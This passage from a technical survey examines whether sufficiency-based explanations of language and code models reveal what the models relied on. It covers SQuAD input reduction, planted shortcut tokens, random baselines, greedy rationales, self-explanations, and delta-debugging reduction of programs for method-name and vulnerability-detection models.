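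One published example partly supports the first reading. In the passage, the Panthers used a practice facility at San Jose State and the Broncos practised at Stanford. The question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the first word removed was "Broncos". The model still answered "Stanford University" with almost the same confidence, although the question no longer specified a team. Removing one of nine words makes the question only slightly unfamiliar, so distribution shift is a weak explanation here. The model may have matched "practice" in the question to the verb in the sentence about the Broncos. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would be a more direct test, because a model that relied on the team's name should then change its answer.

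Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the reduction with BERT and XLNet. Both networks first learn from large amounts of general text, which usually makes a network's confidence a better guide to its accuracy. If poor confidence estimates caused the short fragments, these networks should have needed longer ones. But SQuAD questions still shrank from an average of 11.54 tokens to 2.32 for BERT and 2.65 for XLNet. The researchers therefore doubt the overconfidence explanation. Their results are more compatible with it than they acknowledge, because BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the full one in 85% of cases.

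They make a better case that the leftover words are not arbitrary. When they trained the same kind of network with different random seeds, the reduced questions overlapped by 57.1% on average, against 13.8% for randomly shortened ones. A network trained on one dataset also performed much better on another dataset's reduced questions than on random fragments. On average, the reduced questions closed 46.6% of the performance gap between random fragments and full questions. The CIFAR-10 fragments that Carter and colleagues studied transferred far less well between networks.

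Some leftover words are plainly clues. The question "What's the name of the United Kingdom's sole remaining news cinema?" was reduced to "news", which makes no sense as a question but points to the phrase "news cinema" next to the answer in the passage. In 40% of SQuAD cases, the passage alone was enough and no question words were left, so a sufficient subset of the question explains nothing.

Longpre and colleagues also tried the uncertainty training. People could then answer 43.5% of BERT's reduced questions exactly, up from 32.0%, but BERT's accuracy on questions from other datasets fell by 2.7 points on average over six training sets.

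Both readings are probably right in part. The surviving words often carry information, and models are too confident when given only those words. But a model can answer from "news" alone and still use "cinema" when both words are present. To decide between these possibilities, we need a case in which we know what the model relied on.

### Planting a clue

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created such cases by planting a clue in the training data. They invented tokens that occurred nowhere in the original texts, inserted them into copies of film reviews and online comments, and labelled each copy according to the token, whatever the text said. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. The researchers used three kinds of clue:

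- A single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if a second token is also present.
- Two tokens determine the label by their order.

Before testing any explanation, the researchers checked that the networks had learned the planted clue. An LSTM and a BERT trained on the mixed data were right on at least 99.7% of new texts containing the clue, while versions trained only on the original data were right half the time. Since the labels were unrelated to the rest of the text, the clue must have determined the answers. The networks read whole texts in this check, which avoids the usual problem with fragments. In effect, the check shows that the clue is probabilistically sufficient when real reviews supply the rest of the input.

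The researchers then measured the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, which the table gives as a range over three datasets. For two-token clues, 0.5 typically means that the method found one token and missed the other.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
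| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM, and a method that found one-token clues did not always find two-token clues. The masking method again affected the results. On short film reviews with two-token clues, LIME scored 0.88 for BERT when it replaced words with the unknown-word token and 0.62 when it used the MASK token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT's training on the task included the unknown-word token but not the MASK token.

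All of these methods rank words, and none searches for a sufficient subset. The protocol would suit such a search well, because we know which one or two tokens it should return. Redundant evidence would need some care, because if a planted token for "positive" is added to a glowing review, the search could correctly return "superb" instead. Bastings and colleagues also ran a version in which the token always contradicted the text's original label, which removes this ambiguity, and the results were very similar.

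A planted token is a crude clue, and Bastings and colleagues accept that other shortcuts or larger models might give different results. They also trained each network only once. Even so, unlike a comparison with human judgement, their test can show that an explanation is wrong about the model.

### Comparing explanations with random words

Natural text comes without an answer key, so a score needs some other standard of comparison. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each explanation with 50 random sets of words of the same size. If *s* is the model's score for its original answer, an explanation retains

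[*s*(fragment) − *s*(empty text)] / [*s*(full text) − *s*(empty text)]

In one example, a model gives a film review a score of 0.78 for "positive". The score is 0.50 with no text and 0.72 with only the words "gorgeous" and "seductive". These two words retain 0.22 of the full review's 0.28 increase over the no-text score, or 79%. The win rate is the share of random word sets that retain less.

One study tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on two sentiment tasks, on sorting news by topic, and on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations. Each explanation was the top 20% of tokens, ranked by attention or by gradients. When the other tokens were deleted, the top-ranked tokens did worse than random ones, with an average win rate below 50%, in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and ranking method.

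Nine of the 18 had win rates between 45% and 50%, and only two were below 40%. Basu and Chakraborty report confidence intervals of up to 5.5 points on either side for other settings, so many of these explanations may be no worse than random, though that would still be a poor result. Gradients account for 14 of the 18. For one review containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradients of Llama 3.1 singled out "a", and every random set did better.

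The lowest win rate was 29.5%, for gradients in GPT-2 on e-SNLI. In a separate test of prompts, GPT-2 was right on 31% of these items with the standard wording, about the rate expected from guessing among three labels. A reworded prompt raised the win rate of its gradients from 14.7% to 68.6% with hardly any change in accuracy. An explanation of a guess can still be faithful, but we can learn little from this case about models that can do the task. The formula also makes the better fragment lose when the empty text gives the answer a higher score than the full text does, because the denominator is then negative.

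Basu and Chakraborty repeated the tests with a second masking method, which replaces the hidden tokens with tokens from other texts and tries to exclude any that hint at a label. These are some of the win rates for attention:

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek, short film reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |
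| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The paper treats a win rate above 55% as positive evidence of faithfulness. For attention, the choice of masking method moved 5 of the 28 combinations across that threshold. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithfulness itself depends on how one tests it. It seems more accurate to say that sufficiency depends on the test, because what Llama 3.2 relied on when it read the original sentences cannot depend on a test run afterwards. Either way, it makes sense to follow their advice to use at least two masking methods, include random baselines, and treat a disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation.

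Some researchers leave the model unchanged because they want to audit the version that people use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead defines importance scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of altering the input and the model's training covered such alterations. By this definition, deleting words from the input would not be a valid test of a model trained only on whole texts. The training requirement makes sense for developers who decide before training that they will need to explain the model, but a regulator examining a lender's existing model cannot impose it.

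The comparison with random words is informative for attention and gradients because neither method selects words by running the model on fragments. It would be nearly uninformative for a subset found by search, because a search tries many fragments and keeps one that preserves the prediction. That subset should preserve the prediction better than random words whether or not the model relied on it.

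### Whether good scores mark useful words

Kamp and colleagues tested whether words that are enough for a model's decision are also useful for training, using words that people had marked as reasons in six datasets. They trained four small language models to attend to the marked words. Depending on the model, this improved average performance on 6 to 8 of 14 versions of the tasks. They put most emphasis on BERT's 14% improvement at recognising arguments on topics it had not seen in training.

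The sufficiency score did not predict where such gains would occur. For BERT, datasets with better sufficiency scores tended to gain more, as expected, but the correlation of −0.49 across six tasks could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.33). The score also did not predict how well a network could learn to pick out the marked words.

Surprisingly, BERT and GPT-Neo classified individual texts with poor sufficiency scores more accurately than those with good ones. This is partly because Kamp and colleagues compute the sufficiency difference for the correct label instead of the predicted one. A difference of 0.6 is possible only if the full text gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.6, so a classifier with two labels must be right. A difference of −0.6 means that probability is at most 0.4, so the classifier must be wrong. This result is therefore less sound than the one that found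 no link between sufficiency and learning.

### Explaining the next word

A classifier chooses among a few labels, so it is obvious whether a fragment preserves its decision. A model that writes text makes a long series of choices, and researchers have to say which of them they want to explain. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, take one word at a time. A rationale for the word *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is a smallest set *S* of earlier words from which the model would still predict it:

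minimise |*S*| subject to arg max<sub>*w*</sub> *p*(*w* | *y*<sub>*S*</sub>) = *y*<sub>*t*</sub>

Finding such a set exactly is NP-hard, so their method, greedy rationalization, builds one word by word. It starts with the word just before the prediction and repeatedly adds whichever earlier word most raises the probability of *y*<sub>*t*</sub>. Suppose the model predicted "bark" and the rationale so far is "dogs". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, compared with 0.13 for "hungry" and 0.03 for "and", so the method adds "loud". It stops once "bark" is the most likely next word. In a sentence about the Supreme Court rejecting a challenge to the constitutionality of the death penalty, GPT-2 could predict "constitutionality" from "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the".

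GPT-2 handles such fragments badly unless it is trained on them. Given only "the" at any position but the first, it predicted another "the". Vafa and colleagues also built an artificial language in which the last symbol shows whether a string of 17 random digits contains more ones or zeros. After a few digits the outcome is still uncertain, but one can calculate its exact probability. A network trained only on whole strings was greatly overconfident, as Feng and colleagues suspected of question-answering models. Training on random subsets corrected this. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 further, half the time on full contexts and half the time on random subsets of varying size.

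Sufficiency could not test faithfulness because every rationale is sufficient by construction, so the researchers instead inserted text that should be irrelevant. In one template, a traveller lands in Japan, mentions a terrifying dream about a grandmother, and then says "I was staying in the capital", and GPT-2 predicts "Tokyo" next. The test included only cases where the model predicted the same word with and without the inserted text.

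| Model and method | Average words in rationale | Rationales with no word from the aside |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared GPT-2, greedy | 7.1 | 43% |
| Prepared GPT-2, average of all attention weights | 14.5 | 2% |
| Prepared GPT-2, last layer's attention | 16.7 | 13% |
| Ordinary GPT-2, greedy | 13.1 | 30% |

Greedy rationales were much shorter than those from the other methods. Where an exhaustive search could finish, they were about 1.2 times the minimum length. They always included the key word, such as "Japan", but so did nearly all the rationales from the other methods. The last column distinguishes the methods better, but 57% of the greedy rationales still contained words from the aside. GPT-2 did not need those words when it had the full text. They may have helped it interpret a broken fragment, in which case the rationale is sufficient but misleading.

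Training on fragments almost halved the length of the greedy rationales. In the experiments by Hase and colleagues, it instead made small sufficient subsets harder to find. The difference may come from how models fail without this training. A classifier that is overconfident on fragments will keep its prediction even on very short ones, while a language model that produces nonsense from fragments needs extra words before it makes the right prediction.

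A translation test makes it clearer which words a rationale should exclude. Vafa and colleagues joined two unrelated German sentences, and likewise their English translations, so the words of one translation should not depend on the other sentence pair. Greedy rationales contained an average of 0.12 source words from the wrong pair, compared with 0.40 to 6.25 for the other methods.

### Answers drawn from documents

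Users are more likely to ask which passage in a set of documents led to an answer than why a model chose one word. For that question, the features are sentences or passages, and the "decision" can be the whole answer. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, deletes random sets of sentences from the context, measures how probable the original answer remains, and fits a linear model that gives each sentence a weight. It resembles LIME, with sentences in place of words.

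Like the Shapley values in the toy models, the weights don't show whether either of two passages is enough or the model needs both. Suppose two passages both state that a museum opened in 1968, and the model gives that date if its input includes either one. A plain linear fit to yes-or-no outcomes would give each passage a weight of 0.5, as it would if the model needed both.

A model can also express the same answer in different words. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) therefore has the model write again from only the selected sentences, and uses a separate test of whether one text implies another to score how much of the original output the new one preserves. This score is the sufficiency, and the same score for a second run, which uses everything except the selected sentences, is the comprehensiveness. A good explanation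 therefore has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness, whereas in the measures by DeYoung and colleagues it has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

The second run is a weaker test for language models, because they can often produce the answer from what they learned in training. On biographies, the paper found that this limited what removal could show for every method it tested. If the model learned in training that the museum opened in 1968, it can give the date with both passages removed, even if it copied the date from one of them when they were present. Part of the redundant evidence is then outside the input, so masking the documents cannot remove it.

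Long answers are harder to explain because, when a model works through a problem before answering, its last sentence depends heavily on what it has just written, and the documents may affect it only indirectly. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses a graph to trace influence through the model's own earlier words. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion weights, this improved on the simpler versions of five attribution methods in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average gain was 16%. These comparisons measure how altering the highest-ranked parts of the input affects the original output, so they are closer to tests of necessity than of sufficiency.

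### Models that name their own decisive words

Language models follow instructions, so one can ask them which words mattered. In 2024 Madsen, Chandar and Reddy proposed checking the answer with the removal test, using words the model chooses. The model classifies a text and lists the important words. In a new session, the same model classifies the text with those words replaced by a "redacted" marker. The list passes if the prediction changes.

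Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried to improve the results through training. For each text, they found the word whose redaction most lowered the probability of the model's own prediction, and used that word as the correct reply. They trained two sizes of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, on 50,000 such examples. The table shows how often a single named word passed.

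| Task | 7 billion weights, before and after | 13 billion weights, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 12.0%, 30.0% | 14.0%, 25.5% |
| SNLI | 19.9%, 45.7% | 17.7%, 29.9% |
| News topics | 24.8%, 19.9% | 18.5%, 28.1% |

Even a perfect reply would not score much higher than these figures on the tweets. The words that Doi and colleagues selected by testing every word in turn passed 34.2% of the time for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger. In most tweets, then, even the most influential word could be removed without changing the label, like "superb" in the toy review. When the models could list as many words as they liked, the pass rates on tweets rose from 21.6% to 45.1% and from 23.4% to 43.5%.

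The training examples depended on the model's own predictions, and training on the correct labels instead did not produce similar gains. Doi and colleagues also found that training on one style of explanation improved others, such as rewriting a text to reverse the label. The models may have become better at identifying what influences their own predictions, or they may have learned which kinds of words influence classifiers in general, which requires no information about their own decisions. Asking a different model to name the decisive words, and comparing how often its choices pass the same test, would help distinguish these possibilities.

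### Recent models

A study of newer models made a comparison of that kind, with explanations in free text. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions such as whether a described patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would say about a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

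(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions improve from 80% to 86% correct, for example, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information specific to the model, beyond general knowledge of the task.

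Explanations misled all five predictors in about 15% of cases for the smallest models and 6% to 9% for the leading ones. In a dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, killing four men, rather than swerve and kill four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, which contradicted the principle it had cited.

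These cases differ from the original in at most two respects, so the study tests whether an explanation holds on realistic neighbouring inputs rather than on fragments. The study does not show that a short list of words would do as well as a free-text explanation, because the models could describe in free text how features combine.

Basu and Chakraborty applied their random baselines to ten models accessed through an API, including Grok 4 and Gemini 3, treating each sentence of a model's written reasoning as a feature. Their results disagreed with a plain comprehensiveness score in 53 cases. In 49 of these, the plain score was favourable and the comparison with random sentences was not. Removing any part of the reasoning tended to damage the answer, so a high score did not show that the chosen sentences mattered more than others.

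A preliminary test of three unnamed frontier models counts sufficiency against a model's reasoning. The score is the necessity of the reasoning steps multiplied by one minus their sufficiency, so it is high when removing a few steps changes the answer and a few steps alone are not enough to reach it. On mathematics problems, one model was right 93% of the time and scored 0.86, while another was right 95% of the time and scored 0.01. Basu and Chakraborty call the second model's reasoning "decorative". But a model that can solve a problem without any written steps will also solve it when given a random few of them. The low score shows that the model did not need the steps, but it may still have used them.

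## Shrinking programs while a code model's prediction holds

A tool can answer some questions about a fragment of code, whereas only a person can judge whether a fragment of a positive film review is still positive. Suppose a model calls a function vulnerable, and the function does write past the end of an array. A static analyser, which looks for bugs without running the code, can check whether a fragment of the function still contains that bug. Researchers can then check whether the model's prediction for the fragment is correct.

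Other features of code make fragments harder to work with. Most deletions leave text that does not parse, meaning it breaks the programming language's grammar, and some models cannot process such text. A fragment that parses may still not compile, like the earlier function that lost the declaration of `buf`. Names also carry much of the signal, and a single name can reveal the answer, even though renaming a variable does not change how the program runs.

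A bug also often involves lines that are far apart, such as the line that sets an array's size and the line that writes to the array. Sometimes the relevant line is in another function. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) describes code that looks vulnerable when read alone but is safe because a function it calls, `erealloc`, ends the program before any harm can occur.

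### Delta debugging step by step

Program reduction deletes pieces of a program while some property of it stays the same. The standard method, delta debugging, comes from Zeller and Hildebrandt. According to Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, its original purpose was to shorten bug reports for the Mozilla web browser, which often contained long web pages that were mostly irrelevant to the crash. To explain a model, researchers replace the crash with a prediction, so that a fragment passes the test if the model gives it the same output as the full program. The algorithm works as follows:

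1. Split the program into *n* blocks, starting with *n* = 2.
2. Test each block alone. If one passes, keep only that block and start again with *n* = 2.
3. If none passes, test the program without each block in turn. If one of these versions passes, keep it and lower *n* by one, but never below 2.
4. If nothing passes, double *n* to get smaller blocks. Stop when the blocks are single units and no deletion passes.

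Suppose a function has eight statements. Statement 3 creates an array with ten slots, and statement 6 writes to an eleventh slot. A model outputs "vulnerable" exactly when both statements are present. For now, we ignore whether fragments of the function compile.

| Statements left | Block size | What the algorithm deletes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 4 | nothing |
| 1 to 8 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 to 8 | 2 | 7 and 8 |
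| 3 to 6 | 2 | nothing |
| 3 to 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 3, 6 | 1 | nothing, so it stops |

The result is 1-minimal, but it may contain a smaller sufficient fragment because sufficiency need not be monotone here. Unlike the sufficient input subsets algorithm, delta debugging needs only the model's label, not its score. It accepts the first deletion that preserves the label, so its result can depend on the order in which it tries deletions. In the worst case, the number of tests grows with the square of the program's length.

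*AutoDiDact* (2026) surveys later reducers, which use more knowledge about the input. HDD works through a program's parse tree level by level, T-Rec also shortens individual tokens, and LPR alternates between an ordinary reducer and changes that a language model proposes.

### SIVAND and the onCreate method

Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, applied delta debugging to models of code with a tool called SIVAND. In their main example, the model Code2Vec correctly predicted the name of a Java method, "onCreate", from its body. The method is part of an Android app. It calls `super.onCreate`, the method of the same name in its parent class, and then sets up the screen with `setContentView`. SIVAND deleted single characters from the method for as long as the prediction held.

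| Program | Score for "onCreate" |
|---|---|
| The original method | 1.0 |
| `void onCreate(Bu savate) { s.onCreate(snceState); setContentView(s); }` | 0.99 |
| `id onCreate(Bu save) { s.onCreate(snte);; }` | 0.46 |
| `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate(e); }` | 0.86 |
| `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` | 0.79 |

The model has to predict the name at the start of each line, so the clue is the second `onCreate`, in the call. Nothing about Android is left, and `super` has shrunk to an "s". Rabin and colleagues conclude that the model did not need these other clues, even if it detected them, which is the right conclusion about sufficiency. The score fell to 0.46 and then recovered as more characters were deleted, so the effect of each deletion depended on what else was left.

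They tested four models on two tasks. Code2Vec and Code2Seq predict method names from paths through a program's syntax tree. The other two, an RNN and a Transformer, detect variable misuse, where a programmer has used the wrong variable, and locate both the mistake and the correct variable. The RNN processes tokens in sequence, and the Transformer is the type of network behind today's language models. The table shows the results of reducing, token by token, programs the models had handled correctly.

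| Model | Task | Average share of removable tokens deleted | Average time per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec | Method names in Java | 62.39% | 106 seconds |
| Code2Seq | Method names in Java | 61.22% | 59 seconds |
| RNN | Variable misuse in Python | 93.61% | 3.7 seconds |
| Transformer | Variable misuse in Python | 89.43% | 3.0 seconds |

The figures for the two tasks are not directly comparable, because different tokens count as removable in each. In the variable misuse task, SIVAND had to keep every occurrence of a variable, since each could be the mistake or the correction. The RNN needed almost nothing besides the variables, but those could make up a good part of the function. Overall, the reduced programs kept between a fifth and a half of their original tokens.

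For method names, the fragment had to parse. With Code2Vec, SIVAND tried about 351 candidates per program, and only 37 of them parsed. Almost 34 of those kept the prediction, so only about three were rejected for changing it. SIVAND therefore usually stops because removing more tokens would break Java's grammar, and many of the tokens left may have no effect on the prediction.

SIVAND removed a similar share of the tokens whether the prediction was wrong or right, with averages across the models of 64.8% for wrong predictions and 62.9% for correct ones. For the image networks that Carter and colleagues studied, however, sufficient subsets were larger when the network was right.

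Rabin and colleagues interpret the short fragments as evidence that the models rely on shortcuts. In one Python function, `modified_time`, the code passes the variable `mtime` to a call that should receive `name`. The RNN's fragment kept the code around the faulty call, while the Transformer's kept the later line that assigns a value to `mtime`. A programmer could point to the same clues, since it is odd to use a variable before giving it a value. But Rabin and colleagues argue that a short explanation does not make the rest of a program unnecessary, and that these models' predictions seem not to depend on whether a function is complete or readable. Critics also object that the fragments may not be necessary for the prediction.

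### Different reducers, different explanations

Since the parser rejected most of SIVAND's candidates, an obvious improvement is to generate only candidates that parse. Rabin, Hussain and Alipour (2022), in *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models*, did this with an existing reducer called Perses. Perses parses the program into a syntax tree, removes whole branches when the grammar allows it and the prediction holds, and repeats until it can remove no more. On the same method-name models, it removed 20% more tokens on average than delta debugging and took about half the time, with a drop from 17 minutes to 8 for methods of around 100 lines.

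The reducers produce different reduced programs from the same original. *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, 2022), a preprint of this work, gives the example of a Java method that sets a configuration property and then calls `Main.main(args)`. Code2Seq correctly predicts the name "main" for the original method and for all three reduced versions.

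| Unit of deletion | What is left |
|---|---|
| Characters | `d f(Sg[]r) {y(C,""); Main(ar); }` |
| Tokens | `void f(String[]args) { (""); (args); }` |
| Branches of the syntax tree | `void f(String args) { }` |

The first version suggests that the model recognised the name `Main` in the body. The last has an empty body, leaving only the signature with its parameter `args` of type `String`. The character version has neither of these words intact. Either clue is evidently enough, just as either "superb" or "excellent" is enough in the toy review, and the reducer determines which one a user sees. Rabin presents the three versions as additional explanations that make the model more transparent, but someone who saw only one would get a misleadingly simple account.

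The differences persist across many programs. Rabin and colleagues called a token "key" for a method name if it appeared in at least half of the reduced programs with that name. For "setUp" and Code2Seq, the key tokens were `void`, `throws`, `Exception` and `setUp` with delta debugging, but only `void` with Perses. `void` was also key for "main", "run", "init" and several other names, so it cannot distinguish "setUp" from them. It may have survived only because a Java method needs a return type.

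They also tested whether the key tokens matter in whole programs by renaming variables to `var`. Renaming any variable in an original program changed the prediction in 11% to 14% of cases, depending on the model and the sample. Renaming a key variable changed it in 15% to 38%. The reduced programs therefore give some information about how the models treat full programs, although most renamings of key variables did not change the prediction.

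### Checking whether the bug survived

Unlike a predicted method name, a predicted bug can be checked for independently in the reduced fragment. Suneja and colleagues, at IBM, took functions that a vulnerability detector had correctly flagged and applied delta debugging token by token. They accepted a fragment only if the detector still classified it as vulnerable, it compiled, and it contained either the original bug or no bug. The last condition kept the search from introducing new bugs. When the search ended, they used the static analyser Infer to check whether the original bug remained, and compared line positions where Infer's result did not match the known bug.

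In one example, a function copies 11 characters into an array with room for 10. The reduced version creates the array, measures the text and starts a loop but no longer copies anything, and the detector still classifies it as vulnerable.

Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that a detector flags. Suneja and colleagues proposed a stricter measure:

signal-aware recall = (flagged functions whose reduced version keeps the bug) / (all vulnerable functions)

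The tested models were a convolutional network (CNN), an RNN and a graph network (GNN), which reads a program as a graph of connected parts. Two of the three datasets are artificial. s-bAbI contains only buffer overflows, and Juliet is a test suite with many kinds of bug. The third comes from real GitHub projects such as OpenSSL and FFmpeg.

| Dataset | Model | Recall | Signal-aware recall |
|---|---|---|---|
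| s-bAbI | CNN | 95.4% | 58.4% |
| s-bAbI | RNN | 95.9% | 59.6% |
| s-bAbI | GNN | 99.7% | 62.7% |
| Juliet | CNN | 99.9% | 77.0% |
| Juliet | RNN | 98.6% | 76.0% |
| Juliet | GNN | 99.9% | 76.8% |
| GitHub | CNN | 54.9% | 46.2% |
| GitHub | RNN | 61.8% | 52.4% |
| GitHub | GNN | 69.8% | 60.8% |

The paper's headline result, a drop in recall from the high 90s to below 60%, holds only for the CNN and the RNN on s-bAbI. On real code, where the detectors were much less accurate, shrinking preserved the bug in about 85% of the functions they flagged.

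The search shortened more than 85% of the flagged functions, by 39% to 46% on average. Most of the others stayed the same length because they did not compile on the researchers' machines. Of the 534 Juliet functions that the CNN flagged but the search could not shorten, 476 needed Windows files that the Linux machines lacked. An unshortened function still contains its bug, so these functions presumably raised the signal-aware recall without showing anything about the detector.

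### Whether a missing bug proves that the model ignored it

A reduced version without the bug proves that the detector is wrong about one program, since that program compiles and is harmless. It also proves that the detector can output "vulnerable" without the bug. Neither fact shows what caused that output on the full function.

Shrinking a program can remove the bug even when the model used it, because other code may be enough to keep the prediction. For example, a detector might add 3 for a write past the end of an array and 3 for any `while` loop, then subtract 1, and output "vulnerable" if the total is above 0. A function with both gets a score of 5. If the search deletes the faulty write first, the loop alone still scores 2, so the prediction holds and the reduced program no longer contains the bug. Signal-aware recall would count this detection as a failure, although the bug contributed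 as much to the score as the loop did. If the search deleted the loop first, the bug would remain and the same detection would count as a success.

The results may also depend more on the search than on the models. On the two artificial datasets, the bug survived in largely the same functions for all three detectors (91% overlap on s-bAbI and 96.9% on Juliet). Suneja and colleagues attribute this to quirks of the data that all three networks learned. But if a detector outputs "vulnerable" for nearly every fragment, the final fragment is determined by the compiler and the order of deletions, which were the same for all three. Running each detector on an almost empty function would show whether this happened.

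Some bugs also consist of something missing, such as a check on the length of a text. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) examined the internal computation of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, on 472 samples of C and C++ code. The most important attention components responded to signs of safety, such as boundary checks, and the model seemed to predict a vulnerability when these signs were absent. Deleting code cannot add the missing check, so such a model may keep predicting "vulnerable" through almost any reduction, even though its prediction on the full function would have depended on a relevant fact, the absence of the check.

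Suneja and colleagues call their measure an upper bound because, even when the fragment they found contains the bug, a smaller flagged fragment might not. The measure is an upper bound on how often the detector flags only fragments that contain the bug. But it could be too low or too high as an estimate of how often the detector used the bug in the full function.

### Training on reduced programs

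Reduced programs can also serve as training data. Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, shortened the training programs with delta debugging, this time without using a model. They kept every intermediate version that compiled and had either the original bug or no bug, and labelled each one accordingly. Labelling each version again avoids a problem with training on masked text, where removing "not" from "not bad" can leave "bad" labelled "positive".

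With the GNN on s-bAbI, adding reduced programs equal in number to half the original training set raised signal-aware recall to 96% of recall, more than double its starting level. Adding the same number of ordinary programs did not reliably help. The largest improvement in the study was 4.8-fold. On real code, the ratio of signal-aware recall to recall improved by only 13.3%, though recall rose by 22.1%. The baselines were lower than in the earlier study, partly because the researchers now relied on Infer alone and dropped the more lenient comparison of lines.

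A simpler method, presenting the training programs in order of complexity, improved the GNN's result on s-bAbI by up to 32% but did not help the CNN or the RNN.

These gains are hard to interpret for the same reason as the gains from training text models on fragments. The new training programs closely resemble the fragments the measure uses, and many of them train the detector to label a fragment without the bug as safe. A detector could learn to do this and still respond to the same clues as before in full functions. Accuracy on full functions in the artificial datasets was already high, so it cannot be used to tell whether this happened.

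### Reduction studies of language models

In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of earlier tokens from which a model that writes code still predicts the next token. They use the greedy method of Vafa and colleagues, including its preparatory training on incomplete inputs. They then sort the selected tokens into categories, such as conditionals or punctuation, and count them over thousands of predictions.

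A small Python model, codeparrot-small, relied on indentation and punctuation far more often than on categories such as conditional logic. In a study with 37 participants, the tokens it relied on hardly matched those that people chose. The overlap (tokens in both sets divided by tokens in either) was 0.074 for codeparrot-small, which completes code, and 0.306 for a second model, which writes tests.

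Low overlap with human choices makes these explanations less plausible, but it does not show that they are unfaithful. Indentation is also part of Python's grammar, so a model that ignored it would write broken programs. The two models have 110 million and 400 million weights, far fewer than current coding models, and larger models may rely on different tokens.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies delta debugging to prompts rather than programs. The method shortens the worked examples in a language model's prompt for as long as the model still produces the same output. The parts that remain are enough to guide the model, and finding them does not require access to its weights.

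### Vulnerable functions and their patches

Researchers can test whether a vulnerability detector responds to the bug without using fragments, by comparing its predictions for a function before and after a developer fixed it. Public repositories contain many such pairs. Both versions are real code and nearly identical, so a detector that responds to the bug should give different predictions for them.

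Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, trained five language models with about 7 to 8 billion weights to detect vulnerabilities in C and C++. One dataset combined vulnerable functions with unrelated safe ones, and the other combined the same vulnerable functions with their patched versions. They also trained a second version of each model to write out its reasoning before answering. The table shows how often models trained on the dataset with unrelated safe functions reported a vulnerability.

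| Model | Unrelated safe code | Vulnerable code, paired test | Patched code, paired test | Vulnerable code, with reasoning | Patched code, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8% | 97.5% | 94.4% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 21.7% | 97.8% | 94.4% | 64.2% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 23.7% | 97.0% | 94.4% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-LLM | 30.2% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
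| DeepSeek-Coder | 25.1% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Without written reasoning, the models flagged about 94% of the patched functions as vulnerable, only slightly below the rate for functions that were vulnerable. With reasoning, they flagged fewer functions of both kinds, and the gap between the two rates grew only from 2 or 3 percentage points to between 3 and 6. Huang and colleagues credit reasoning with reducing false alarms, but correct alarms fell by nearly as much, so the models became only slightly better at recognising a fix.

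The 94% figure may be inflated. The same models caught only 80% to 85% of vulnerable functions when the safe code was unrelated, but 97% in the paired test. Both datasets drew on the same vulnerable functions, so the two tests must have contained different selections of them. Many of the vulnerable functions in the paired test may have been in the training data, and a model that had memorized them would also flag their near-identical patches.

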